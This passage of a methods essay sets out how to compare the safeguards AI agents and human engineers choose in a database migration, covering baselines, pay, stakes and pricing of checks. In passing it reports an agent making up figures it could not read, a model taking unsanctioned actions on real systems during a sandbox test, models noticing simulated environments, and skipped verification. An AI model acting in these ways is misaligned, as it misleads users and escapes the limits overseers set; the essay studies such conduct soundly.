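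A recording tool saved every mouse and keyboard action the people took, with a screenshot each time. The researchers then turned each recording into a workflow, a sequence of steps each with a recognisable goal. A program first split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. This produced too many pieces, so a language model merged related neighbouring ones. The model then described the goal of each small step and grouped the steps into larger ones, up to the whole task.

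Wang and colleagues compared workflows by having a language model match their steps and people correct the matches. They report that human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. In their detailed results, the share is 74.6% across all human–agent pairs and 84.4% when they include only agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI tools.

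The match was much weaker one level down, where a step such as "clean the data" divides into smaller ones. The agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used programs, and only 7.1% for people who did not. Safeguards usually appear at this finer level, so two workflows can look nearly identical in outline but contain quite different checks.

Wang and colleagues describe checking but don't count how often it happened. Proficient people often verified their work partway through, by opening a file to see whether an image had come out properly, for example, or by going over a calculation. They did so more often when a program had produced the output. Most of the agents also checked that a file existed, or looked at its contents, after creating it. Their work was still unreliable, with an average success rate of 47.3%, compared with 84.6% for people. One agent that couldn't read a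 set of scanned bills made up the figures.

On tasks that both groups completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for OpenHands with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. If an agent's checks are also 10 to 26 times cheaper, the reference model's price slope implies that the agent would make about one and a half to two more checks than a person at the same stakes. An agent that makes two more checks than an engineer may therefore be weighing costs in the same way.

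### Why raw counts mislead

The human recordings contained an average of 981.1 actions and the agent recordings 33.8, a ratio of 29 to 1. This ratio doesn't measure the difference in work, because a person's action might be typing a short phrase, whereas an agent's might be writing an entire file. It also depends on how actions are counted. The recording tool originally registered 5,831.1 actions per person, which would have made the ratio 173 to 1, but the researchers merged successive keystrokes and scrolls to make the recordings more comparable. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, they also had to infer the actions from the explanations and screenshots that the products displayed.

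Counts of checks also miss the checks that people make by looking at a visual interface. Someone who types a figure into a spreadsheet sees the total change and notices if it is absurd. An agent that fills in the same spreadsheet with a program doesn't see the result until it opens the file, which the log records as a check. Wang and colleagues note that people who build something by hand in a visual interface have less need to recheck it later. In the database job, an engineer whose administration tool displays the row total beside each table can compare the totals without running a command, while an agent has to run two queries. A raw count would make the agent look more cautious than the engineer, even though both learned the same thing.

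Screenshots only partly solve this, because an engineer may not have read a total that was on the screen. The simplest remedy is probably to have both groups do the job through typed commands, so that nobody learns the row counts without asking for them. Engineers who prefer a visual tool may work less naturally this way. Where that matters, the experimenter could ask engineers to say aloud what they are looking at, and count the facts they verified instead of the commands they ran.

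Comparisons between agents also depend on how safeguards are counted. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports one software task that two models each attempted five times. Claude Opus 5 ran more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, an average of 9.2 compared with 3.6. But tests made up a smaller share of Opus's actions, 13% compared with 18%, because Opus took an average of 69.8 actions and Sol took 20.2. Sol also inspected its workspace more often, 7.0 times compared with 5.8.

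Agents can seem to check their work almost always or only rarely, depending on whether a study counts finished solutions or individual edits. Luo, Wei and colleagues found that agents checked nearly all their complete solutions. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which also used Terminal-Bench tasks, counted how often an agent ran a recognised checking command after editing a file and before its next edit. Across seven models, agents ran a check in a later turn after only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns. For one model, Qwen3.8-Max, the figure rose from 8.7% to 16.5% when the count included checks in the same turn as the edit. The two papers used different models and software, but much of the contrast surely comes from what they counted.

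### VeeReview

Another approach is to examine the finished work, instead of the recordings, for evidence of checking. Dautovi and Wu (2026) did this in *VeeReview* with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers review before accepting. They took pull requests by five coding agents from a public collection and tried to match each with a human one from the same project, within 90 days and of similar size where possible. This produced 1,454 matched pairs from 741 projects.

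VeeReview is based on the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a kind of test. For example, a change to the logic inside one module calls for a unit test, which exercises that module alone. VeeReview labelled a pull request "build-only" if it contained the work but no evidence of the corresponding check. It used a language model, Qwen3 32B, to judge three of the four levels and a fixed rule for the fourth, based on whether the change included test files or a test file with a similar name already existed.

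Dautovi and Wu had predicted in advance that agents would leave out evidence of checking more often than people. VeeReview found the opposite at every level:

| Level of the work and its test | Decided by | Build-only, agents | Build-only, people | Odds ratio | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance test | Model | 64.8% | 74.0% | 0.62 | 4% |
| System design and system test | Model | 56.8% | 70.1% | 0.52 | 32% |
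| Architecture and integration test | Model | 61.2% | 64.5% | 0.86 | 60% |
| Module design and unit test | Rule | 42.3% | 48.4% | 0.70 | 44% |

An odds ratio below 1 means agents were less likely to leave out the evidence. The difference was statistically significant at every level except architecture.

Before the study, Dautovi and Wu required VeeReview to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time at every level. Two people then labelled 25 pull requests without seeing VeeReview's answers, and resolved their disagreements with the first author. VeeReview's agreement with the resulting labels, shown in the last column, ranged from 4% to 60%, which is the reason to distrust the other columns.

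The human labels were not a sound standard either. The two raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.154, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The plan had required at least 0.61. One rater seems to have judged pull requests by whether maintainers had accepted them, giving a favorable label on the requirement level to 20 of the 21 accepted ones and only 1 of the 4 others. It is therefore unclear how much of VeeReview's disagreement with the human labels came from its own errors.

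Errors of this kind could produce the whole difference between agents and people. Judged by the agreed labels, VeeReview wrongly denied credit to people more often than to agents, enough to add about 20 percentage points to the agents' apparent advantage. The largest gap it found in the share of work with matching evidence was 18 points. However, the bias almost disappeared when VeeReview was judged by one rater's original labels. Its results were also inconsistent. When Dautovi and Wu ran it three times on 19 pull requests, the labels differed in 25% of the comparisons between runs.

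Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model's verdict partly reflects how a pull request is presented. Agents linked their work to a recorded issue more often than people did (29.7% compared with 11.6%) and included tests more often (32.5% compared with 23.7%). When Dautovi and Wu recalculated the results as if both groups had the same mix of links, tests and sizes, the agents' lead in matching evidence shrank at the three levels that the model judged but remained between 6.8 and 10.8 points. At the level decided by a rule, the lead fell from 6.1 points to −1.2, with an interval that included zero. Adjusting for tests partly removes what this level measures, but the interval still included zero without that adjustment. The conclusion seems plausible, though the model also judged different kinds of evidence from the rule, so presentation may not explain the whole contrast.

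A pull request is an incomplete record, because a programmer may run every test before submitting a change and leave no sign of it. The commands that people and agents run are much better evidence for comparing their safeguards.

### Rules before judges

The main counts of safeguards should come from a program that applies fixed rules to command logs. From a log, the program can determine whether and when a person or agent made a copy, how long it took, and whether they had run the same command before. It produces the same result every time, and a confident description of the work cannot affect that result.

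Fixed rules still need to be audited against human judgment. VeeReview's rule never changed its answer, yet it agreed with the human labels only 44% of the time, and it accepted a test file with a similar name without checking whether the test covered the change. The program that Luo, Liu and colleagues built did much better. In two rounds covering 294 runs, human annotators also flagged at least 93% of the runs it flagged for excess checking, and it found at least 92% of the runs they flagged. The annotators came from the same team and applied the same written rules, so the audit shows that the program follows its rules, but not whether the rules identify real excess. Precision was lower, at 15 of 19 flagged runs, for a model that the team had trained to check less. An experimenter should repeat the audit for each new agent, and for people.

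Some entries need judgment, such as whether two checks were truly independent or why a worker stopped. A language model could make these judgments if it first passed a test that the experimenter had set in advance. The records should conceal whether a person or an agent did the work, and the model should judge each record several times to show how often its answers change. Two people should label a sample separately, and if they can't agree, the category needs a better definition before anyone attributes errors to the model. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates full recordings of coding agents, describes labelling them by hand as exhausting and error-prone. It also reports an informal impression that a model agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

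A model's judgments are easier to verify in the database task because the experimenter planted the errors and knows where they are. If a model judges that comparing addresses would have caught a problem that counting rows missed, the experimenter can test this by running both checks on the damaged data.

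## Building the human baseline

Planted errors show which checks would have worked, but finding out how many checks a professional would make requires observing professionals. The experimenter must decide whom to recruit, how to pay them, and what tools and rules to give them, and each choice can raise or lower the number of checks they make. No known published study has tested how these choices affect unrequested safeguards, so the case for each option rests mostly on reasoning, with some evidence from hospitals, software companies and economics laboratories.

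### Who counts as skilled

The simplest rule is to recruit people whose jobs include moving databases, since a company would otherwise give the work to one of them. Job titles and years of experience are easy to verify but don't guarantee good judgment about costs. Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012), in *Managers and Students as Newsvendors*, compared experienced procurement managers with students in a stock-ordering game and found broadly the same bias in both. The managers made no better use of information or training than the students, although the more educated and more senior managers did better.

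It is also useful to give candidates a work test in which they move a small practice database, and to accept those whose data arrive intact. The test should not reward safeguards, because the experimenter would then be choosing how careful the baseline group is instead of measuring it. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) monitored 2,443 software engineers in a study that ran for two and a half years. Half of them did no testing in the programming environments that the researchers recorded. Rejecting such engineers as unskilled would make the baseline group more careful than the profession as a whole.

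The engineers should also be as new to the database as the agent is. If a company wants to compare the agent with its own staff, those staff should form a separate group.

Professionals who volunteer for a study may differ from colleagues who don't. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, sent 1,231 survey invitations to developers on a research panel run by the software company JetBrains and received 67 complete responses. Of the 62 respondents they kept, 36 had at least 11 years of professional coding experience. People who agree to spend a day moving a stranger's database may be unusually conscientious, or they may need the work. An experimenter can't remove this problem but can recruit through several channels and see whether the counts differ by channel.

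### How many people each task needs

Wang and colleagues compared workflows using three people per task, which is too few for counting safeguards. If the engineers' counts have a standard deviation of 2 checks, the 95% confidence interval around the average for three engineers is about 5 checks either way, wider than most of the differences in the reference model. With 15 engineers, it is about 1.1 checks either way.

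The experimenter also needs to see how the number of checks changes with the stakes. In the reference model, a tenfold rise in stakes adds 1.43 checks. With the same standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level requires about 31 engineers at each level of stakes. These figures depend on an assumed standard deviation, so a small pilot should measure it first.

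The baseline should also include unusual people, because the test is whether an agent falls outside the human range. A sample of 15 engineers has a 46% chance of including none of the most cautious 5% of the profession, so an agent that makes more checks than any of them could still be within the human range. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 59 engineers.

Engineers from the same company share habits, so a sample that includes colleagues is less informative than its size suggests. The correction for correlated votes that Kohli applied to AI judges also applies here. If the correlation between colleagues' counts were 0.2, forty engineers from one company would provide only about as much information about the profession as 4.5 independent engineers. Five engineers from each of eight companies would provide as much as about 22.

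### How to pay them

How an engineer is paid can directly change how many checks they run. An engineer on an hourly rate earns more by checking for longer, while one on a fixed fee gives up free time for every check and may stop too early. A bonus for success encourages extra checks, because another check can only improve the chance of earning it. If the engineer pays nothing for checks, the bonus makes it profitable to keep checking as a success maximizer would.

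Bonuses make more sense in tests of ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological tests, includes an invented example of a well-described human baseline, in which 15 experts receive $200 an hour plus $50 to $200 for high scores. That is reasonable when the aim is to find out how well people can do, but a study of safeguards needs to measure how much protection people choose when they have to pay for it. A fixed fee, minus a stated charge for each safeguard and a deduction for failure, comes closer to the cost-weighing agent's problem, though a deduction alone won't make the stakes feel real.

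Participants should not learn in advance that the study is about checking. The experimenter can truthfully describe it as research on how people move databases and explain the rest afterwards. The time limit should be long enough that nobody stops because of it. In the STREAM example, three experts outside the baseline group try the test first, and their times are used to set the eight-hour limit.

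### Which tools, and whether to allow AI

Engineers work most naturally with their own tools, but these tools affect how much effort a check takes and how good it is. Someone with a script that compares every row can run a strong check in a minute, while someone without one may spend an afternoon writing it. These differences also change the slopes, so both groups should have the same commands and comparison programs in the main comparison. The experimenter could let a smaller group of engineers bring their own tools to see how much the restriction matters.

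Whether to allow AI help is a harder choice. If an engineer asks an assistant to verify the move, the log partly records the assistant's choice of safeguards, and the human baseline starts to resemble the agents under test. The experts in the STREAM example have internet access but no AI assistance. But many professionals now use AI assistants in their daily work, and taking them away changes more than how they check that work. Sergeyuk and colleagues compared two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used AI with logs from 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code, deleted significantly more of it and switched between tasks more often.

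An experimenter who can afford two groups should randomly assign engineers to work with or without an AI assistant, which would show directly how the assistant affects their safeguards. If there is only enough money for one group, it is better to bar AI, because the test is about how people decide whether a safeguard is worth the resources it takes. A company that only wants to know whether an agent would behave differently from its current staff should allow whatever AI tools the staff normally use. Whether or not AI is allowed, the experimenter needs a screen recording, because remote participants can easily consult an assistant unnoticed.

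### Working alone or under an employer's rules

Professionals usually work under rules. A company may require a backup or a colleague's approval before any deletion. A test that keeps these rules gives a realistic picture of engineers' work, but a backup the rules require is not a safeguard the engineer chose.

Nurses in one hospital study double-checked medicines far more often when the hospital required it than when it was optional. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, and 93.5% of these received a complete double-check. For the other 1,577 doses, a double-check was optional, and nurses did one 26.3% of the time. The rule probably doesn't explain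 the whole gap, because the hospital may have required checks for the medicines that nurses would have worried about anyway.

For the database job, the main baseline should come from engineers who work alone and without rules about safeguards, as the agent does. A second version could give the engineers and the agent the same written rules. Engineers will still bring habits from their employers, so the experimenter should ask them afterwards which rules they normally follow.

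### What procedure demands, what people say and what they do

"Professional practice" could mean at least three things: what written procedures require, what professionals say they do, or what observers see them do. These can differ so much that an agent looks careless by one standard and overcautious by another.

Compliance at the children's hospital was excellent if the procedure requires only that a second nurse take part. But only 36 of the 3,563 required checks were independent, so there was almost no compliance if the second nurse has to check independently.

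Westbrook and colleagues also looked for medication errors. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The odds of an error were 29% lower where nurses chose to double-check (odds ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.95), but required double-checks made no significant difference (0.89, 0.65 to 1.21). These results don't establish that people check better when they see a reason to, because the two intervals overlap heavily and nurses may have chosen doses that differed from the rest in other ways.

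Compliance also varies between hospitals. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports rates of roughly 50% to almost 100% across observational studies. Nurses skipped checks when they were busy or interrupted, or when no second nurse was available. Some deliberately skipped them when the risk seemed low, which is roughly what an agent would do if it weighed the risk against the effort of checking.

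Even a completed check may miss an error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff made 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together and missed the error. In another hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did.

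Written procedures don't necessarily set the right amount of protection either. Each double-check in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Together, these figures imply about 124 hours of checking for each error prevented, though this is only a rough guide because they come from different studies. Spending that long could be worthwhile to prevent a fatal overdose but wasteful to prevent a vitamin from being given an hour late.

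Surveying professionals is much cheaper than observing them. *Medical error in neonatal units* collected answers from 89 Italian units about their double-checks during drug preparation. About a third reported checking every drug, 38% only high-alert drugs (those for which a mistake is especially dangerous), and 27% none. These answers can't show how many of the checks were independent or how often busy nurses skipped them.

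Software engineers seem to overestimate how much they test. Beller and colleagues asked engineers what share of their time they spent on testing, and the average answer was half, while recorded activity put it at a quarter. Some of the difference may be testing that the software didn't record, because engineers ran it from the command line or on a separate server instead of inside the programming environment. Sergeyuk and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their survey respondents noticed few changes from AI apart from higher productivity, while the logs showed large changes in editing. But the 62 people surveyed were not the 800 in the logs, so this doesn't show that anyone misjudged their own work.

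Observed behavior should therefore be the main baseline. Interviews can still reveal checks that the log didn't record. Written procedures also matter, because an agent may have learned from manuals how to move a database. If it follows them literally, it could add far more safeguards than the observed engineers do, simply because the engineers don't follow the manuals. The difference would then be between rules and practice, and the agent would not be maximizing safeguards.

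Observation needs trained observers. *Are Paediatric Nurses at Risk of Harm From Dosage Form Manipulation Practices* also draws on observations across nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers had backgrounds in nursing or pharmacy. Before collecting data, they attended workshops, practiced, and had to reach a kappa of at least 0.7 on the main items, far above the agreement between VeeReview's two human raters. The nurses had agreed to the observation, though, and people who know they are being watched may check more than usual.

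### People are not an ideal standard

Even perfect observation would only show what professionals do, which may not be what they should do. The clearest evidence comes from the newsvendor problem, in which a buyer must order stock before knowing how much customers will want. Spare stock works like a safeguard because it protects against a shortage, but the buyer loses money on whatever is left over.

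The best order quantity covers demand with a probability equal to the critical ratio. This ratio is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit too many.

*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) describes an experiment in which a product sold for 12 francs, unsold units were worthless, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. When a unit cost 3 francs, each missed sale lost 9 francs of profit and each leftover unit lost 3 francs. The critical ratio was 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, so the best order was 225. When a unit cost 9 francs, the ratio was 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, and the best order was 75. The cost-weighing agent uses the same rule. At a cost of 3 francs, another unit is worth ordering if it has more than a 25% chance of selling, and the 225th is the last unit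 that does.

The 34 MBA students in the experiment each placed 30 orders. Before deciding, they could look up the range of profits for any quantity. They still ordered too few units of the high-profit product and too many of the low-profit one. Risk aversion can't explain this, because it would have led them to order too few of both. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that people start from average demand and don't move far enough from it, or that they dislike having guessed wrong in either direction.

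The mistake can be expensive. A buyer who always orders the average of about 150 units earns an expected 903 francs on the high-profit product, compared with 1,017 for the best order. On the low-profit product, the same order earns an expected 3 francs, compared with 114 for the best order.

The bias has proved robust. UT Dallas' *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, a page on a preregistered repeat of the experiment with a target of 40 students per site, reports a full replication. According to *Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game*, the bias persists with strong incentives, different kinds of feedback and different descriptions of the task. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties*, found it again when pairs of sellers competed on price. (Older language models such as GPT-4 lean the same way,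 as Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found.)

People can learn to do better, but they seem to need a lot of practice. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes an experiment by Cary Deck in which people saw a new result every few seconds. After hundreds of results, their orders moved closer to the optimum. Database engineers get far less feedback. An engineer who moves ten databases a year, each with a 5% chance of a serious error, would see one such error every two years on average.

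If the bias carries over to safeguards, professionals will add too few when protection is cheap compared with the loss and too many when it is expensive. Their stakes slope and price slope would then be flatter than the cost-weighing agent's. The bias may not carry over, because newsvendors have average demand as an obvious starting point, and someone deciding how many checks to run on a database has no equivalent.

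### Measuring the gap from people and from the optimum

One could object that a biased baseline is useless, and that the experimenter should compare the agent only with the calculated optimum. It is true that people alone can mislead. In this example, the best orders come from Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment and the others are invented:

| Buyer | Order when a unit costs 3 francs | Order when a unit costs 9 francs | Reduction |
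|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| Typical person | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Agent that weighs costs well | 220 | 80 | 140 |
| Agent that only avoids running out | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The agent that weighs costs well seems erratic when compared with people, because it orders 40 more units than they do in one case and 40 fewer in the other, but it is always within 5 units of the optimum. The agent that only avoids running out orders more than both people and the optimum in both cases. When a unit becomes more expensive, its excess over people grows from 120 to 180 units, while its excess over the optimum grows from 75 to 225. Because people's orders are biased, comparing this agent with them understates how little it responds to price.

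The optimum includes only the costs the experimenter thought of. If nearly every engineer makes two more checks than the optimum, they may be biased, or they may know that a failed move would also damage their reputation or ruin a colleague's weekend. The experimenter should therefore report how far the agent is from both the engineers and the optimum in every condition. If the engineers differ from the optimum, the experimenter can ask them what they were protecting against.

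The comparison should also use the whole distribution of human results, not just the average. Suppose half of the engineers make two checks and half make eight. An agent that always makes five matches the average but resembles none of the engineers. A more informative measure is the percentage of engineers who added at least as many safeguards as the agent did in a typical run.

Forty runs of one agent show how consistent it is, which can't be learned from the differences among forty engineers. Having some engineers each move several similar databases would show how consistent each person is, which is the fairer comparison for the agent's repeated runs.

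### What to disclose

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know how the experimenter built it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts, and although it covers chemical and biological tests, its items on human baselines suit almost any task. The right-hand column adds what a study of safeguards would need:

| STREAM's items on human baselines | Additions for a study of safeguards |
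|---|---|
| Number of participants, their qualifications and the method of recruitment | Their employers, their familiarity with the database, and how many failed the work test |
| Summary statistics, with a measure of uncertainty | The full distribution of safeguards in each condition, and the calculated optimum |
| Differences between the people's test and the AI's | The price of each safeguard for each group, and any difference in permissions or interface |
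| Time allowed and time spent | How many people used all the time available |
| Resources, such as internet access and software | Rules on AI help, and any employer's procedures in force |
| Method of motivating participants | The fee, any bonus or deduction, and who paid for each safeguard |

At minimum, STREAM requires a report to state the number and qualifications of the participants, their summary statistics, and the time and resources they had. For full credit, the report also needs the other items in the left-hand column. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a study could meet every item even if its participants were badly chosen.

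These items can change how readers interpret a result. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three AI models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

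Their own comparison shows why differences between the tests matter. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the same test when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all. The database job could easily have a similar mismatch, for example if the engineers had to ask permission for each extra server and the agent could start one with a single command.

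## Varying the stakes and the price of a safeguard

Once the engineers and the agent have the same tools and permissions, the experimenter can vary the cost of a failed move and the price of a check in a factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the two. Three losses ($1,000, $100,000 and $10 million) and three prices per check ($1, $10 and $100) make nine versions of the database job, one for each cell of the reference model's table. The database, the rest of the wording, the copying tool's 5% error rate, the time limit and the maximum number of checks stay the same in all nine.

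### Why both have to vary

Suppose an agent makes six checks when $100,000 is at stake and each check costs $1. The agent may be weighing the cost of each check against its benefit, it may have a habit of making six checks, or it may be a satisficer that stops once the expected loss is below $1. An experimenter who tests only this condition can't tell caution from habit, however many times they repeat it.

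Varying only the price is not enough either. An agent that always spends about $40 on checks will run forty when they are $1 each, four at $10 and none at $100. It looks sensitive to price, but it would spend the same $40 to protect $1,000 as to protect $10 million. Varying only the stakes would not expose a satisficer with a standard in dollars, which responds to the stakes but not to the price.

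Varying the stakes and the price in one experiment also halves the number of runs needed. Ten runs of each version make 90 runs, and all 90 are used to estimate both slopes. Two separate experiments would need 180 runs for the same precision. If counts have a standard deviation of 2 checks, the 95% margin of error is about 0.11 for the stakes slope and 0.22 for the price slope, compared with a predicted size of 0.62 for each. The price slope is less precise because the prices span a factor of only 100, while the losses span a factor of 10,000.

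*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) used a similar design with six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent inherited six one-line memories about a business, could verify two of them against source records, and then chose one of five actions. Each block of runs contained every combination of three factors. One factor was which records the agent received after it asked for two. It got either the two it asked for, a pair that always included the critical record, or a pair that included a random record other than the critical one. This separated an agent's choice of what to verify from the effect of seeing the right record.

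Blocks are useful with AI agents because a company may update a model during a study. If each block contains all nine versions of the database job in random order, an update affects the versions about equally. Every run should also start in a fresh session, with no memory of the others.

An engineer who did all nine versions would remember the earlier ones and soon guess the purpose. Each engineer could instead do three jobs in random order, each on a different database, chosen so that each loss and each price appears once. The experimenter can also analyze each engineer's first job separately, since the engineer had not yet seen any other figures.

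### Three ways to make a loss matter

The simplest way to vary the stakes is to describe the loss in writing. The work order could include a line with the estimated cost of losing the data, and only the figure would change between versions. This allows stakes of any size, but the subject may not believe the figure, or may read a very large one as a request for extra care.

The experimenter could instead take away part of a bonus if the move fails, but using real money limits the range of stakes. Since the reference model depends only on the ratio of the loss to the price, a $200 deduction with checks at 20 cents, $2 and $20 matches the table's $1,000 row. The $10 million row would need checks that cost between 0.002 and 0.2 cents, and few people would care about paying that. An AI model has no use for $200. The deduction is only a sentence in its instructions, and the figure affects it only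 if training has made it respond to such figures.

In a third method, failure does real damage inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. The engineer or agent could be given three linked jobs, where the first moves the customer data and the other two depend on it. If the move loses records, the engineer or agent must rebuild them before continuing. The experimenter raises the stakes by making the damage slower to repair, although no engineer will accept a repair that takes 10,000 times as long.

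The sandbox must have no connection to the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

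But a closed environment may be less convincing. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra without access to a real network and used other language models to simulate every tool. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning frequently included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it.

The methods also differ in whether the subject sees any consequences during the job, which can change behavior. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten models in ethical dilemmas and report in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* that the rate of misaligned behavior rose to 98.7% without external feedback. The models are now old, and the dilemmas did not concern safeguards. Still, all nine versions of the database job should give the same kind of feedback, or the experimenter could mistake the effect of feedback for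 the effect of the stakes.

### What "the same stakes" can mean

When a company stands to lose $10 million, the engineer risks only a fee and perhaps some reputation, and it is unclear whether a model risks anything. The experimenter can still make the company's loss identical in both cases, because the engineer and the agent both work on its behalf and read the same figure. But they may care about that figure to different degrees, and there is no obvious way to make them care equally.

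This problem affects the slopes less than it affects the counts. If an engineer treats every loss as a hundredth of its stated size, the reference model predicts about three fewer checks in each cell, but the same slopes except where the count reaches zero. Comparing how much each group's count changes is therefore safer than comparing the counts.

The stakes slope does change if someone underreacts to large increases in the loss. An engineer who reacts to a hundredfold rise in the loss as if it were tenfold has a stakes slope of 0.31 instead of 0.62. Comparing the two slopes can reveal this, because the price slope stays at −0.62. A stakes slope much smaller in magnitude than the price slope suggests that the subject treated the large losses as smaller than stated. If the experimenter cannot make the stakes equal for the two groups, they should claim only that the groups responded differently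 to the same stated loss.

### Floors and ceilings

A comparison of how two groups respond to higher stakes can also fail if one group's rate is already zero and cannot fall further. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 1,649 people in the US and a range of language models the same choices between two ways an AI could handle a request. In four of the ten scenarios, one option respected the user's autonomy, for example by writing an impulsive resignation letter as requested. People chose that option 54% of the time when the stakes were low and 46% when they were high. The newest GPT, Gemini and Llama models in the study never chose it at low or high stakes.

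These models never chose autonomy, even at low stakes, so a choice between two options could not show whether high stakes made them even less inclined towards it. Mitic and colleagues interpret the zero shares as a loss of sensitivity to stakes, because older models in most families had chosen autonomy more often at low stakes. The older models' results show that the low-stakes share fell, but not how the newest models would respond to stakes on a question where they were less certain of the answer.

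Results were mixed among the newest models that ever chose autonomy. Claude chose it 28% of the time at low stakes and 14% at high stakes, while Grok chose it 33% and 41% of the time. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 usable answers, too few to detect a gap as small as the eight-point gap found in people. The low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios also differed in subject. The database experiment avoids this problem by changing only the size of the loss.

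The database job also has a floor, because an agent cannot make fewer than zero checks. With $1,000 at stake, an agent that weighs costs but thinks errors are a fifth as common as they are makes two checks at $1 each and none at $10 or $100. The experimenter therefore cannot see whether it would respond to the rise from $10 to $100. Real agents sometimes skip checks that take little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives five examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and labels two of them "cheap verification skipped".

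A ceiling can hide a response in the same way. With a limit of ten checks, an agent that would otherwise make twelve at one price and fifteen at another would make ten at both. The experimenter should run a pilot to confirm that counts in the middle cell are well above zero and well below the limit. If many counts are zero, raising the error rate gives both groups more reason to check, and recording the minutes or dollars they spend is more informative than recording only whether they checked. But making no checks when $10 million is at stake and each check costs $1 would suggest carelessness.

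### Four ways to charge for a check

The most direct way to put a price on a safeguard is to charge money for it. Some cloud databases charge for each query according to how much data it reads, so it is realistic for the experimenter to charge the company's account for each comparison. The subject should see the price before running a comparison and the remaining balance afterwards.

Waiting time is a less suitable drawback to attach to a safeguard. An engineer may find a ten-minute wait tedious or may use it to answer email. A model does not get bored, and the wait makes no difference to it unless there is a deadline. A delay that affects the company is better, such as keeping its website offline while the check runs. Even then, ten minutes adds 8% to a job that takes an engineer two hours, but about 70% if an agent can do the job in 14 minutes. That difference in speed is roughly what the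 Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recordings showed.

AI companies also sell faster responses, which gives waiting a market price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A fast mode doubles both prices and writes up to 2.5 times as fast. A check that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,500 costs 50 cents at normal speed and a dollar in fast mode. If the check normally takes a minute, almost all of it spent writing, fast mode saves up to 36 seconds for the extra 50 cents. At the maximum speed, that is about $50 per hour saved.

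When the number of checks is limited, using one means giving up another. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, an agent that verified one memory could verify only one more. This tradeoff can be compared between people and models without any conversion. But unused checks are worthless at the end, so even an agent that weighs the benefits of checking against its drawbacks has a reason to use them all. A fixed allowance is therefore good for studying where a subject uses its checks, but it reveals little about how many checks the subject thinks are worth making.

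The fourth option is a reward discount, in which every check reduces the score for a successful move by a fixed percentage. With the reference model's error rates, a cost-weighing agent makes one check at a 1% discount, three at 0.1% and four at 0.01%. These match the table's counts for losses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times the price. However, a percentage discount does not let the experimenter vary the stakes and the price separately. Multiplying the reward by 100 also multiplies the discount in points by 100, so the best number of checks stays the same. A fixed deduction in points avoids this problem.

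### When equal prices are not equal burdens

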